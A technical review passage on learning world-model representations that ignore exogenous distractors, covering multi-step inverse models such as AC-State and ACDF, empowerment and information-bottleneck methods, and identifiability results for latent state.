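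An encoder can learn to distinguish positions 1 and 4 when the agent's first action is predicted from images two steps apart. From position 2, the agent can reach 4 in two steps only by going forwards twice. To reach 1, it has to step back once and stand still once. The first action differs, so confusing 1 with 4 makes the prediction worse.

*Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) describes another weakness of one-step models. If the images display the agent's last action, as a control panel might, the encoder could record the display and ignore everything else. Predicting across longer gaps between observations prevents this, unless the display shows all the recent actions.

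### AC-State

Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, trains an encoder $\phi$ and a predictor $f$ together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{k\sim\{1,\dots,K\}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f(a_t\mid\phi(o_t),\phi(o_{t+k}),k)\big].$$

The model predicts only the first action of each $k$-step path. An encoder that kept the whole image would also minimise the prediction loss, because extra information does not make an ideal predictor less accurate. AC-State therefore looks for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that minimise the loss.

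In practice, it approximates this choice with an information bottleneck in two stages. A penalty limits how much information the network's output contains about the image, and vector quantisation then replaces the output with the nearest of a fixed number of learned codes. The agent counts transitions between codes to build a table it can use for planning.

Lamb and colleagues argue that, with unlimited data, the smallest encoder recovers the endogenous state exactly. They assume an exogenous block MDP with finitely many endogenous states and deterministic endogenous transitions. The agent must be able to reach any endogenous state from any other in at most $D$ steps (the diameter), and they take $K=D$ to be sufficient. The data-gathering policy must cover every state and action without responding to the exogenous state. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions exclude continuous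 control and irreversible damage.

A random policy meets the conditions on data but may explore slowly. AC-State can instead choose a rarely visited code as a goal, take one random action and then follow a planned route. The model is trained to predict only the random action. If the encoder is imperfect, distractors can still influence the route, and the assumption that the policy does not depend on them no longer holds exactly.

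An obstacle that blocks a robot's arm belongs in the endogenous state, as does the wind that moves a boat. The colour of a block does not, even if the task is to fetch the red one, unless fetching the wrong block forces the robot to try again. For tasks that end as soon as the agent earns its reward, Lamb and colleagues suggest also training the encoder to predict rewards.

### A robot arm, nine mazes and a house

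Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved among nine positions. They collected 14,000 samples over six hours of random movement, with a television, flashing lights, toy birds and passing people in view. They then used a probe to read the arm's true position from each learned state, and compared the learned transitions with the true ones.

| Method | Position accuracy | Error in transitions |
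|---|---|---|
| AC-State | 99.83% | 0.52% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.75% | 16.6% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.05% | 66.1% |
| Predicting the next image | 21.30% | 76.4% |
| Autoencoder | 20.82% | 82.2% |

The one-step model also discarded the background, but it failed to distinguish between the three positions in the middle row of the grid. Lamb and colleagues had predicted this error because a one-step model can merge those positions without losing accuracy.

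In a second test, the image showed nine mazes, each with its own moving agent, and the recorded actions controlled only one agent. AC-State recovered that agent's state almost perfectly from 3,000 samples. Lamb and colleagues then added actions that sent the agent back to the start, which made random exploration ineffective. With 25,000 samples, AC-State used planned exploration to reach all 68 states and learned the transitions without error. Agents that used contrastive learning or an autoencoder reached 20 states, and an agent that predicted future images reached 25. A random policy covered no more than a quarter of the maze.

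The agent did better in this maze when it had more codes. With 50 codes for the 68 states, it explored 81 per cent of the states and the transition error was 25 per cent. With 70 codes, it explored 98.5 per cent with an error of 4.4 per cent, and the error fell to zero only with 80. A designer who doesn't know the number of states should therefore allow some spare codes, so the learned encoder may not be quite the smallest possible.

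The third test used 20,000 transitions from Matterport, a simulator built from images of real houses. At each location the agent received a panorama of 12 images, and the camera's elevation changed at random among three levels. AC-State identified locations more accurately than the three baselines, retained less information about elevation and used the fewest surplus codes. However, the "action" it had to predict was the next location, so the training labels identified the places the encoder was supposed to learn. This makes the house test weaker than the arm test, where the labels gave only directions of movement.

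### Two states that need a longer path

In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine and colleagues describe two gaps in the argument for AC-State. One concerns the claim that $K=D$ is enough. An agent might have four states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. From $a$, one action leads to $b$ and the other to $d$. Both actions lead from $b$ to $c$, and from either $c$ or $d$ back to $a$. The most steps needed to get from one state to another is three, as from $d$ to $c$, so $D=3$.

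Only the action at $a$ makes any difference, so it is the only one that the later image can help to predict. The possible later states are:

| Steps after $a$ | If the agent first went to $b$ | If the agent first went to $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b$ | $d$ |
| 2 | $c$ | $a$ |
| 3 | $a$ | $b$ or $d$ |
| 4 | $b$ or $d$ | $a$ or $c$ |

For the first three steps, $c$ and $d$ never appear in the same row. Because the predictor receives $k$ as an input, it can tell them apart even if they share a code, which stands for $c$ after two steps and $d$ after one or three. After four steps both states are possible, and they indicate different first actions. An encoder trained with $K=3$ can merge them, although the agent can control which of the two it will occupy four steps later.

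Levine and colleagues define the witness distance between two states as the smallest $k$ for which some starting state has a path of exactly $k$ steps to each. No action from that starting state can begin $k$-step paths to both states, because the state it led to would then reach both in $k-1$ steps. The action-prediction loss therefore separates any two states once $K$ reaches their witness distance.

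They prove that this distance is at most $2D^2+D$ whenever it is finite. For $D=3$ the bound is 21, although four steps are enough in the example. They also construct environments in which AC-State fails for every $K$ below roughly $D^2/2$, so in the worst case the number of steps must grow with the square of the diameter.

The problem disappears if the agent can stand still in at least one state, because it can wait there until the lengths of two routes match. $K=D$ is then sufficient. Lamb and colleagues' robot arm could stay where it was, which may be why this gap did not affect their results.

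### States that no number of steps can separate

The other gap appears when the endogenous transitions are periodic, meaning the agent can return to a state only after multiples of some fixed number of steps. Suppose going left at $a$ leads through $b$ and $c$ back to $a$, while going right leads through $d$ and $e$ back to $a$. Both loops take three steps, and actions make no difference at the other states.

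If the agent leaves $a$ and is in $b$ or $c$ before it returns, it must have gone left, so the predictor can identify that action without distinguishing $b$ from $c$. After the agent has returned to $a$, its position gives no information about the original choice. Longer paths don't distinguish $b$ from $c$ either, because the two are always one step out of phase and no starting state can lead to both after the same number of steps. Their witness distance is therefore infinite, and AC-State merges them for every $K$.

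The resulting model is useless for precise planning because from the merged state the agent sometimes moves to $a$ and sometimes stays put, depending on whether it was really in $c$ or $b$.

### ACDF

Levine and colleagues' repair, ACDF, raises the limit on $k$ and adds a second loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln g(\phi(o_{t+1})\mid\phi(o_t),a_t)\big].$$

Here $g$ predicts the next code from the present code and action. If $b$ and $c$ share a code and are equally common, the best prediction from that code is a fifty-fifty guess, with a loss of $\ln2\approx0.69$. Separate codes reduce the loss to zero. On its own, the forward loss would allow the encoder to collapse by giving every input the same code, but the actions could not be predicted from that code.

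Both changes are necessary. In the four-state example, $c$ and $d$ both lead to $a$, so the forward model can predict the next state even if they share a code. It therefore does not separate them, and ACDF needs paths of at least four steps. Levine and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently long paths and unlimited data, the smallest encoder that minimises both losses is a correct endogenous encoder.

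If the agent on the ring of six positions cannot stand still, ACDF's definition counts the three-code encoder as correct even though it merges opposite positions. The agent's position alternates between odd and even numbers whatever it does, so this alternation is an exogenous clock. The codes A, B and C, together with the clock, identify all six positions. An agent rewarded only at position 4 would still have to know whether its position was odd or even, to distinguish position 4 from the opposite one.

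Levine and colleagues ran their tabular tests in environments with ten possible observations, so they could check every possible encoder. They ran each test 50 times. In a non-periodic environment with five endogenous states, ACDF found a correct encoder of minimal size in every run, even with $K=1$ and 200 steps of experience. AC-State never found one with $K$ below 7. With $K=7$ and 3,200 steps, it found one in 96 per cent of runs.

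In a harder environment with ten endogenous states and no noise, ACDF needed $K=13$ and AC-State needed $K=22$ to succeed in nearly all runs with 16,000 steps. Raising $K$ further reduced AC-State's success rate, from 98 per cent at $K=22$ to 30 per cent at $K=30$. An action from long ago has little effect on the present state, so its effect is harder to detect in limited data.

In tests with images, both methods learned a usable encoder in all 20 runs on the original nine mazes. Levine and colleagues then replaced each maze with a track of 40 states and a period of ten. They counted a run as successful if the agent reached its goal on at least 98 per cent of 1,000 planned routes without seeing new images on the way. ACDF succeeded in 19 of 20 runs and AC-State in one.

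The largest finite witness distance on these tracks was also ten, so the theory required $K=10$. But ACDF succeeded with $K=1$ and failed in every run with $K=5$ or $K=10$. In this experiment, the improvement came from combining a one-step inverse model with a forward model, and the long paths required by the proof made training worse.

The forward loss is also awkward to optimise because the codes it predicts change during training, so Levine and colleagues let it update the encoder only every fifth training step. They considered two alternatives without this problem, but both can fail. Predicting every action on the path still allows some states to merge. Artificially repeating frames, to imitate an agent that can stand still, also freezes the background, and the encoder can then lower its loss by recording exogenous information.

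### ACRO and recorded data

Islam and colleagues apply multi-step action prediction to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from recorded data without collecting more. Their method, ACRO, uses the same prediction task as AC-State but produces continuous features and has no bottleneck. Once the encoder is trained, it stays fixed, and a standard offline algorithm learns the policy from its features.

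Surplus information enlarges the input and can also undermine the guarantees of many offline algorithms. These algorithms repeatedly replace an estimate of future returns with the reward plus the estimated return from the next state. Their guarantees usually require Bellman completeness, meaning that the algorithm can represent each updated estimate. Islam and colleagues prove that estimates built on the endogenous state satisfy this condition, while some that include exogenous information do not.

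Suppose the features record a television screen's colour but not the scene, which determines the next colour. An early, inaccurate estimate of future returns might depend on colour. The next update would then depend on the scene, which the features omit. Dropping the colour too avoids the problem.

Islam and colleagues built offline benchmarks with three kinds of distractor: a different background video in each episode, a fixed picture beside the scene, and a display of nine agents, only one of which the actions control. They report that ACRO outperformed all the baselines on data from policies of varying quality. In a grid world where the agent could push or pull a block, an encoder trained on 500,000 samples discarded the noise but recorded both the agent and the block, even though the agent's own movement did not depend on the block.

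ACRO has no bottleneck, which weakens its theoretical protection against distractors. Recording the background does not help the encoder predict actions, but the action-prediction objective does not penalise it.

### Policies that watch the background, and random transitions

The guarantees no longer hold when the recorded policy responds to the background. Suppose a robot goes around a box on the left nine times out of ten when a television is bright, and on the right nine times out of ten when it is dark. Both routes reach the same place after two steps. The robot's positions at the start and end do not reveal its first action, so an encoder that ignores the television can only guess, and its average loss is 0.69. Encoding the television's brightness reduces the loss to 0.33. Training therefore favours keeping a distractor that has no effect on where the robot's actions take it.

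After a single step, the robot's position already shows which side it chose, so the brightness adds no information about that choice. Multi-step models are more vulnerable here than one-step models because several first actions can lead to the same later state. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* objects more generally that inverse-model methods assume data from policies that ignore uncontrollable features. It instead proposes that the agent gather its own data while maximising its influence over future states, an objective called empowerment.

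Too little randomness in the policy causes another problem. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the first image alone is enough to predict the action. The encoder then only has to record what the expert's choice depends on.

When endogenous transitions are random, the background still cancels from Bayes' rule, but the argument that the encoder keeps every necessary distinction no longer holds. For instance, a robot might call a lift that is equally likely to be an express, which takes one step, or a stopping lift, which takes two. If the robot's actions inside have no effect, knowing the type of lift doesn't help predict any action, so AC-State can merge the two types. A planner would still need the type to predict the arrival time.

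ACDF's forward loss does not resolve this case. The model cannot predict which lift will come if it uses separate codes, or when the robot will get out if it uses a shared code. The uncertainty is $\ln2$ either way, so the preference for fewer codes favours merging them. Levine and colleagues point to an algorithm by Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) that allows random endogenous transitions, in a setting where the dynamics can differ between time steps. They also mention an extension of AC-State by Wu and colleagues (2023) to environments where one image does not reveal the full state.

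### Inverse models inside recent world models

In recent world models, action prediction is usually one part of a larger training loss. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), many effective world models omit action prediction, while others use it as light regularisation. *EnvRL* (2026) pairs one-step action prediction with next-state prediction, the combination that worked best for ACDF on the periodic tracks.

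*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) introduces SMWM, a method that *CF-JEPA* uses for comparison. According to *CF-JEPA*, SMWM uses the inverse model for another purpose, relying on action prediction to prevent collapse. SMWM's lower success rates with many rectangles show that action prediction was not enough to make it robust to distractors.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct an entire action sequence from its first and last latent states. This is meant to retain unstable modes, patterns of movement in which small deviations grow, as when a pole begins to fall. Levine and colleagues' counterexample shows that predicting the full sequence does not by itself guarantee a complete state. The method also trains a predictor of future latent states, which might recover some of the missing distinctions between states, but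 the ACDF proof does not cover the method's continuous latent states.

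## Empowerment and information-bottleneck objectives

An inverse model can predict an action only if the later state contains information about that action. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information about its actions that an agent could put into the later state. Some methods maximise empowerment so that the encoder records what the agent controls. An information bottleneck instead limits how much information the encoder can keep.

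### What an agent can reach

Lamb and colleagues credit the idea of empowerment to Klyubin and colleagues (2005). The empowerment of a state $s$ is the largest mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$ that any way of choosing actions can achieve:

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. For example, an agent in the open on a grid can move north, south, east or west to four different cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. In a dead end, three of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so only two outcomes are possible and its empowerment is 1 bit. The mutual information between action and outcome reaches 1 bit only if the agent takes the exit half the time. If it chose all four moves equally often, the mutual information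 would be 0.81 bits.

$A$ can also stand for a sequence of actions. In a house with two rooms, the doorway then has the highest empowerment, because the agent can easily reach either room from there.

Now add a television with present picture $b$ and next picture $B'$. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(A;S',B'\mid s,b)=I(A;S'\mid s,b)+I(A;B'\mid S',s,b).$$

The last term is zero because neither the action nor the agent's new position affects the next picture. A television that shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures adds 10 bits to the image, but the agent in the open still has an empowerment of 2 bits.

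Recording the television neither raises nor lowers the empowerment objective, so an encoder that records it scores as well as one that doesn't. Lamb and colleagues object that empowerment methods lack the information bottleneck that AC-State uses to remove such unneeded information. They also object that these methods don't require a policy that is independent of the exogenous state. If the policy depends on that state, an inverse model can learn to record the television.

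### InfoPower

Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL*, add an empowerment term to a world model that has no image decoder. Their method, InfoPower, maximises $\sum_t I(o_t;z_t)$, the information that the latent state $z_t$ contains about the image, subject to

$$\sum_t\big[I(a_{t-1};z_t\mid z_{t-1})+I(r_t;z_t)-\mathrm{KL}_t\big]\ge c_0.$$

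The first term in the constraint is for empowerment and the second for reward. $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is Dreamer's penalty for information that the model could not predict. While the latent state falls short of $c_0$, training increases the weight on the constraint. If the latent state is too small to hold the whole image, it should therefore encode what the agent controls and what predicts reward before it encodes the background. The agent cannot control a traffic light, so the latent state has to encode it because of the reward term.

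InfoPower estimates the empowerment term with the bound

$$I(a_{t-1};z_t\mid z_{t-1})\ge\mathbb E\big[\ln q(a_{t-1}\mid z_t,z_{t-1})\big]+H(a_{t-1}\mid z_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is a one-step inverse model and the entropy $H$ measures how varied the actions are. Bharadhwaj and colleagues claim to prove that maximising this information recovers the controllable part of the state. Their proof shows that an encoder that keeps exactly this part reaches the maximum. But an encoder that keeps the entire image reaches it too, and so can one that merges opposite positions on a ring, as one-step inverse models may do. Any preference for the controllable part has to come from the limited size of the latent state and the other terms.

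Adding $\ln q$ to the reward as a bonus draws the policy towards actions with recognisable effects. The bonus leaves out the entropy, so on its own it would also favour an agent that always took the same action, even though such an agent creates no information.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested InfoPower on Control Suite tasks with colour videos in the background. In a third of the videos, a similar robot moved behind the real one. On Walker Stand they also varied the size of the video window within the 64-by-64 image. The returns after a million steps were:

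| Method | 32×32 window | 40×40 window | Full image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 240 | 197 | 157 |
| DBC | 390 | 320 | 221 |
| Dreamer with a contrastive loss | 590 | 550 | 485 |
| InfoPower | 650 | 644 | 624 |

InfoPower's scores fell only slightly as the window grew. Its lead over the contrastive Dreamer was within the spread between runs for the smallest window, but larger for the full image. When every background showed a copy of the agent's own body, InfoPower scored 278 on Walker Walk and the next-best method scored 164. Both scores are poor compared with the 980 InfoPower earned on the same task without distractors. With greyscale driving videos, InfoPower was roughly level with TIA on most tasks.

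### The ablation and the choice of bound

The contribution of the empowerment term seems to depend on how InfoPower estimates the information about the image. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried two lower bounds, NCE and NWJ. If we read their two non-reconstructive versions of Dreamer as InfoPower without empowerment, the returns on Walker Stand were:

| Bound | Without empowerment | With empowerment |
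|---|---|---|
| NCE | 485 ± 86 | 481 ± 30 |
| NWJ | 480 ± 93 | 624 ± 80 |

With NCE, the latent states became more similar to the simulator's true states, but the return did not improve. This result comes from a single task, so it doesn't establish that NWJ is better in general. In a separate test, removing the bonus only from the policy hurt performance most in the first 200,000 steps of tasks with sparse rewards, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from exploration.

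Both bounds can be far below the true information. NCE trains the model to pick the image that belongs to a latent state from a batch of $N$ images, and its estimate cannot exceed $\ln N$. With 1,000 images the limit is 6.9 nats, even if the latent state contains 20 nats of information about the image. Once the model picks the right image every time, encoding more detail does not improve the objective. The objective is also the same whether the model recognises the image by the robot or by the background. Bharadhwaj and colleagues include other frames of the same video in the batch, which makes a slowly changing background less useful for picking the right image.

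The NWJ bound is

$$I(X;Y)\ge\mathbb E_{p(x,y)}[f(x,y)]-e^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{p(x)p(y)}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big].$$

It has no such ceiling but is sensitive to errors in the learned function $f$. If $f$ is too high by 1 everywhere, the first average rises by 1 and the second term grows by a factor of $e$, which lowers the estimate by 0.72 nats. For two records of the same coin toss, which share 0.69 nats of information, the estimate would fall just below zero.

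### The information bottleneck

An information bottleneck looks for a code $z$ of the input $x$ that maximises

$$I(z;y)-\beta I(z;x).$$

The designer's choice of target $y$ affects what the representation keeps. Suppose $y$ is future rewards, and recording a robot arm takes 3 bits and adds 2 bits about $y$, while recording a television takes 10 bits and adds none. With $\beta=0.1$, storing the arm raises the objective by $2-0.3=1.7$, and storing the television lowers it by 1. But if $y$ is the next image, and the television's current picture provides 8 bits about it, storing the television raises the objective by $8-1=7$. A $\beta$ above 0.8 would remove the television, but also any information about the robot that predicts less than 0.8 bits of the next image per bit stored.

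In a sequence, the model can also use the past to predict part of the code. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, make the agent pay only for the rest. Their method, RPC, changes the reward to

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\lambda\big[\ln m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)-\ln\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $m$ predicts the next code without the new observation. If a code costs 5 bits and $m$ already supplies 4 of them, the agent pays for 1. An ordinary bottleneck compares every code with the same fixed distribution and charges for all 5 each time. On a walking task with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, RPC earned 3,562, a bottleneck with a recurrent network 1,978, and the other bottleneck methods about 530.

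Because the information penalty is part of the reward, it changes the agent's behaviour as well as its encoder. In a driving simulator, RPC agents overtook less and kept a greater distance from the car in front, since driving close to other cars requires more information. In the earlier traffic-light example, the light is green or red with equal probability, so its colour carries one bit of information. Seeing the colour raises the average reward from 0 to 0.5, so reading it exactly is better than never looking only if the penalty is less than 0.5 per bit. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that agents that use few bits often receive less reward on the training task. Their policies coped better with missing observations, heavier bodies and reduced friction, but these tests provide little evidence about robustness to video backgrounds.

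### RePo and unfamiliar backgrounds

Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, apply the same kind of charge to Dreamer and remove the image decoder. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\ln q(r_t\mid z_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}_t\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

RePo trains a latent state to predict the reward while limiting how much new information it can take from each image. Zhu and colleagues report that RePo learned faster and reached higher final returns than Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDPs and DBC on six Control Suite tasks with video backgrounds. They also tested it on a wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions. After 15,000 steps, the robot reached the goal in 62.5 per cent of trials with RePo and in none with Dreamer. Performance depended heavily on the information limit $\epsilon$.

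A decoder trained afterwards on RePo's latent state could reconstruct the robot but little of the background. The policy still did not automatically transfer to new scenes. An encoder trained on a plain background can produce erratic codes when it first receives a video background, even if the robot moves exactly as before.

Zhu and colleagues therefore retrain only the image encoder in the new scene and keep the dynamics and policy. The new codes have to fall within the range of the old ones but don't need the same distribution, because an agent that acts badly at first visits different states. The procedure also uses ten pairs of matching trajectories, recorded in the old and new scenes, to align the codes. On three tasks it nearly restored the original performance within 50,000 steps, but it worked worse without the pairs, which would be hard to record in a real room.

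### Two views, and past and future

Fan and Li (2021), in *DRIBO*, define relevance without rewards. They make two altered copies, or views, of each image and assume that only what the copies share is relevant. With $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(2)}$ as the latent states of the two views, the encoder minimises

$$-I\big(s^{(1)}_t;s^{(2)}_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(s^{(1)}_t)\,\|\,p(s^{(2)}_t)\big),$$

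where $D_{\mathrm{SKL}}$ averages the KL divergences in both directions between the encoder's distributions for the two views. On the Control Suite the views are random crops, so both usually show the background video. By the method's own assumption the video is then relevant, and the penalty removes little more than the position of the crop.

DRIBO nevertheless worked well. Fan and Li trained agents with background videos of people arranging flowers and tested them with videos from other categories. After 880,000 steps, DRIBO's returns averaged 25 per cent higher than the second-best method's, and removing the penalty made them much worse. The mutual-information term may explain part of DRIBO's success, because it trains the encoder to distinguish frames of the same video, and a slowly changing background is little help with that. Fan and Li suspect that this hurts DRIBO in games whose layout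 stays fixed, since the encoder may neglect the layout. That can't be the whole explanation, because DRIBO scored highest of the compared methods on the game Maze, where the walls don't move.

*Denoised Predictive Imagination* (Dave and Rueckert, 2024) learns a latent state by compressing the past and predicting the future. Its objective rewards reconstructing images and predicting transitions, and penalises information about past images and latent states. Each step is in the future of earlier steps and the past of later ones, so the terms for latent states nearly oppose each other, and the result depends on their weights.

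With unfamiliar colour videos, DPI scored 263 on Cheetah Run, 454 on Walker Walk and 658 on Cartpole Swingup. The best scores among nine other methods were 122, 250 and 181, and Dave and Rueckert note that just spinning the pole in Cartpole Swingup scores 150 to 200. On Cup Catch, DPI scored 332 ± 576 over three seeds, consistent with one nearly perfect run and two failures. Dave and Rueckert attribute the high score to episodes that began with the ball already in the cup, and report that DPI struggles when rewards are sparse.

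The other methods did far worse in Dave and Rueckert's tests than in their own papers. Iso-Dreamer, for example, scored 250 on Walker Walk, while Pan and colleagues reported 911. Dave and Rueckert used colour videos from many categories, removed the ground from the image and tested on videos the agents had not seen, so scores on "video backgrounds" from different papers are not comparable.

| Method | What the latent state must help predict | What the method penalises |
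|---|---|---|
| InfoPower | image, last action, reward | information the past does not predict |
| RPC | good actions | information the past does not predict, charged as lost reward |
| RePo | reward | information the past does not predict |
| DRIBO | latent state of the other view | differences between the views |
| DPI | images and transitions | information about past images and latent states |

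### Predictable backgrounds and useless controls

Zhu and colleagues justify RePo's penalty by assuming that irrelevant changes are unpredictable. A video that repeats every 100 frames breaks this assumption. The model needs $\ln100\approx4.6$ nats to find its place in the loop, and after that it can predict every frame, so the penalty averages less than 0.01 nats per step over a 500-step episode. Storing the loop doesn't help RePo, but the penalty barely discourages it. DPI's decoder encourages the model to keep the loop, because the loop makes up much of the image. The predictability of continuous video would also explain why StarWM needed reward prediction to keep up with other methods when the background videos played in order.

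Empowerment excludes the loop but counts useless things that the agent controls. If a robot can move its arm to four positions and switch a television between 64 channels, the arm provides 2 bits of empowerment and the television provides 6. An encoder with limited capacity would store the channel before the arm's position, and an agent that maximised empowerment would go to the remote control. A bottleneck on unpredictable information does not remove the channel either, because the action predicts it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' tests could not reveal this problem because the backgrounds did not respond to the agent.

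Predicting only the reward does not require the encoder to store the channel, but when every reward is the same, RePo, like bisimulation, does not require it to represent even the arm. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that RePo's world model covers only its training task, and suggest predicting several rewards at once. Empowerment still provides a training signal without rewards.

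## What can be recovered from data, and under which assumptions

The training objectives described so far score an encoder by what its latent state can predict. They do not ensure that separate latent variables represent the robot's arm and the television behind it, and an agent can discard the television only if they do. Latent variables are called identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly has the same ones, up to some stated ambiguity. Proofs of identifiability assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they show what a method could recover at best.

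### Two models that fit equally well

Suppose an image shows an arm at height $s_1$ and a lamp with brightness $s_2$, and the two are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The joint density of $s_1$ and $s_2$ depends only on $s_1^2+s_2^2$, which equals $u^2+v^2$, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A decoder can convert them back to $s_1$ and $s_2$ and produce exactly the same images. Neither more images nor a lower reconstruction error will show which model is right. But an agent that drops $v$ keeps only $u$, which depends equally on the arm and the lamp.

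Other distributions don't solve the problem when the image is a nonlinear function of the latent variables. A model can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair and undo the stretching. The new variables are independent, have the original distributions and still mix the arm with the lamp.

### Which kind of recovery control needs

| What the data determine | What may still differ from the true variables | What this is enough for |
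|---|---|---|
| Each variable | order, and the sign or scale of each variable | changing or monitoring one variable |
| A group (blockwise) | any invertible re-coding within the group | dropping the other groups and training a policy on this one |
| The whole state up to a linear map | every latent variable may mix all the true ones | reading off any variable with a linear probe |
| The whole state up to an orthogonal map | a rotation or reflection of the whole state | planning by distance to a goal, as well as linear probes |

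Group recovery suits a policy network, because the network can learn to undo a re-coding of its inputs. An orthogonal map preserves distances but may mix the signal with the noise. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that planning in a rotated latent state gives the same best plan as planning in the true one, provided that the costs don't change under rotation. A cost that depends on the arm's distance from its target but not on the lamp does change under rotation, unless the planner first identifies the latent direction that represents the arm.

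Recovering each variable separately matters when another program has to act on one of them. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can shift the knife as well.

### Time, actions and rewards

Correlations across time steps can reveal the rotation. Suppose the arm moves slowly, so that its successive heights have a correlation of 0.9, while the lamp flickers, so that its successive values have a correlation of only 0.1. The correlation between $u$ now and $v$ one step later is then $(0.9-0.1)/2=0.4$. The true variables have no such cross-correlation, so a model in which each variable evolves independently fits them but not the rotated ones. If both the arm and the lamp had a correlation of 0.9, the rotated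 variables would have no cross-correlation either, and the rotation would again be undetectable.

Even then, actions help: if they move only the arm, every mixture that contains the arm responds to them, so a latent variable constrained not to respond can contain only the lamp. The other latent variable could still be the arm plus some of the lamp. Requiring the random changes in the two latent variables to be independent can rule this out.

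Reward provides similar information. If reward depends only on the arm's height, a single latent variable that must predict reward by itself has to encode the height and has no capacity left to encode the lamp.

In the linear case, Huang and colleagues work out how much of an action-sufficient representation (ASR) the data determine. Their model is

$$o_t=Cs_t+e_t,\qquad r_{t+1}=c^\top s_t+d^\top a_t+\epsilon_{t+1},\qquad s_{t+1}=Ms_t+Ba_t+\eta_{t+1}.$$

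Under some technical assumptions, the variances and covariances in the recordings determine the noise in the images and rewards, the direct effect of the action on the reward, and the effect of an action on all later images and rewards, but they determine the latent state only up to multiplication by an orthogonal matrix $U$. Replacing $s$ with $Us$, $C$ with $CU^\top$, $c$ with $Uc$, $M$ with $UMU^\top$ and $B$ with $UB$ changes nothing the agent can observe.

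This rotation ambiguity is a problem for ASRs, because they keep or drop whole variables. If reward equals the arm's height, it equals $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ in the rotated model. Both $u$ and $v$ then have arrows to the reward, so the ASR keeps both, and with them the information about the lamp. Huang and colleagues penalise the number of arrows, which favours the unrotated model, but their proposition does not prove that the penalty recovers it. In a linear system one can instead keep only the combinations of variables that affect present or future reward, here $u+v$. These combinations rotate along with the state, so the same information is kept in either model.

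### IFactor's theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that the four groups in IFactor are blockwise identifiable even when images are nonlinear functions of the latent state. They write the image and the return as one function,

$$(o_t,R_t)=f(s^r_t,s^{\bar r}_t,\eta_t),$$

where $s^r$ contains the reward-relevant variables, $s^{\bar r}$ the others, and $\eta_t$ everything else that affects the return. The image depends on all the latent variables, while the return depends only on $s^r_t$ and $\eta_t$.

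The theorem assumes that $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image and the return together determine the latent variables and the noise. The return is a single number and is already needed to determine the noise, so in effect the image must determine the whole state. Like the block assumption in exogenous block MDPs, this rules out settings where objects are hidden from view or where the state includes speeds that a single frame doesn't show.

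The other assumption is that the Jacobian of $f$, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each latent variable, varies enough from state to state. Linear functions fail this assumption because their rates of change are constant. For example, if the return is always $s_1+s_2$, it contains no information about the difference $s_1-s_2$, so a model could put that difference in the irrelevant group and a distractor in the reward-relevant group. If the return is $s_1^2+s_2^2$, the two rates vary separately, and both variables can be identified as relevant from the return.

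The proof separates the variables by control and by reward, then combines the two results. In the cartpole scene with the adjustable green light, only the cart and the light respond directly to the action, which separates them from the pole and the background. Only the cart and the pole affect the return, which separates them from the light and the background. The estimated controllable, reward-relevant group is then a function of the cart and the light, and also a function of the cart and the pole. Both descriptions hold, so the group can depend only on the cart, the one variable they share. Similar arguments isolate the other groups.

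The step about actions requires that actions move the controllable variables in enough different ways, a condition missing from the theorem. For example, suppose a dimmer brightens two lamps by the same amount while each flickers at random, and a third lamp, which the agent can't control, flickers in the same way. If the flicker is Gaussian, the scaled difference between the first two lamps behaves exactly like the third lamp. If all three lamps affect the reward, a model can then put that difference in the uncontrollable group and mix the third lamp into the controllable one. This swap would not harm IFactor's policy, because the policy receives both reward-relevant groups.

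The theorem also assumes, as IFactor does, that latent variables affect each other only across time steps. If a button changed a screen in the same step, the randomness in the button would also affect the screen, and the two would no longer be independent given the previous state and action. In the three-part Denoised MDP, $z$ depends on the current $x$ and $y$. Liu and colleagues argue that its latent variables are therefore not identifiable without additional interventions on the latent state.

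The theorem was tested on synthetic data generated to satisfy its conditions. Predicting each group's estimated variables from its true ones gave an average $R^2$ of 0.984 over the four groups, and predicting the true ones from the estimated ones gave 0.985. The highest score between groups that should not match was 0.25. The Denoised MDP and five other methods recovered the groups less accurately. Of those five, four assume independent sources, which the data did not have, and the fifth does not use actions or rewards.

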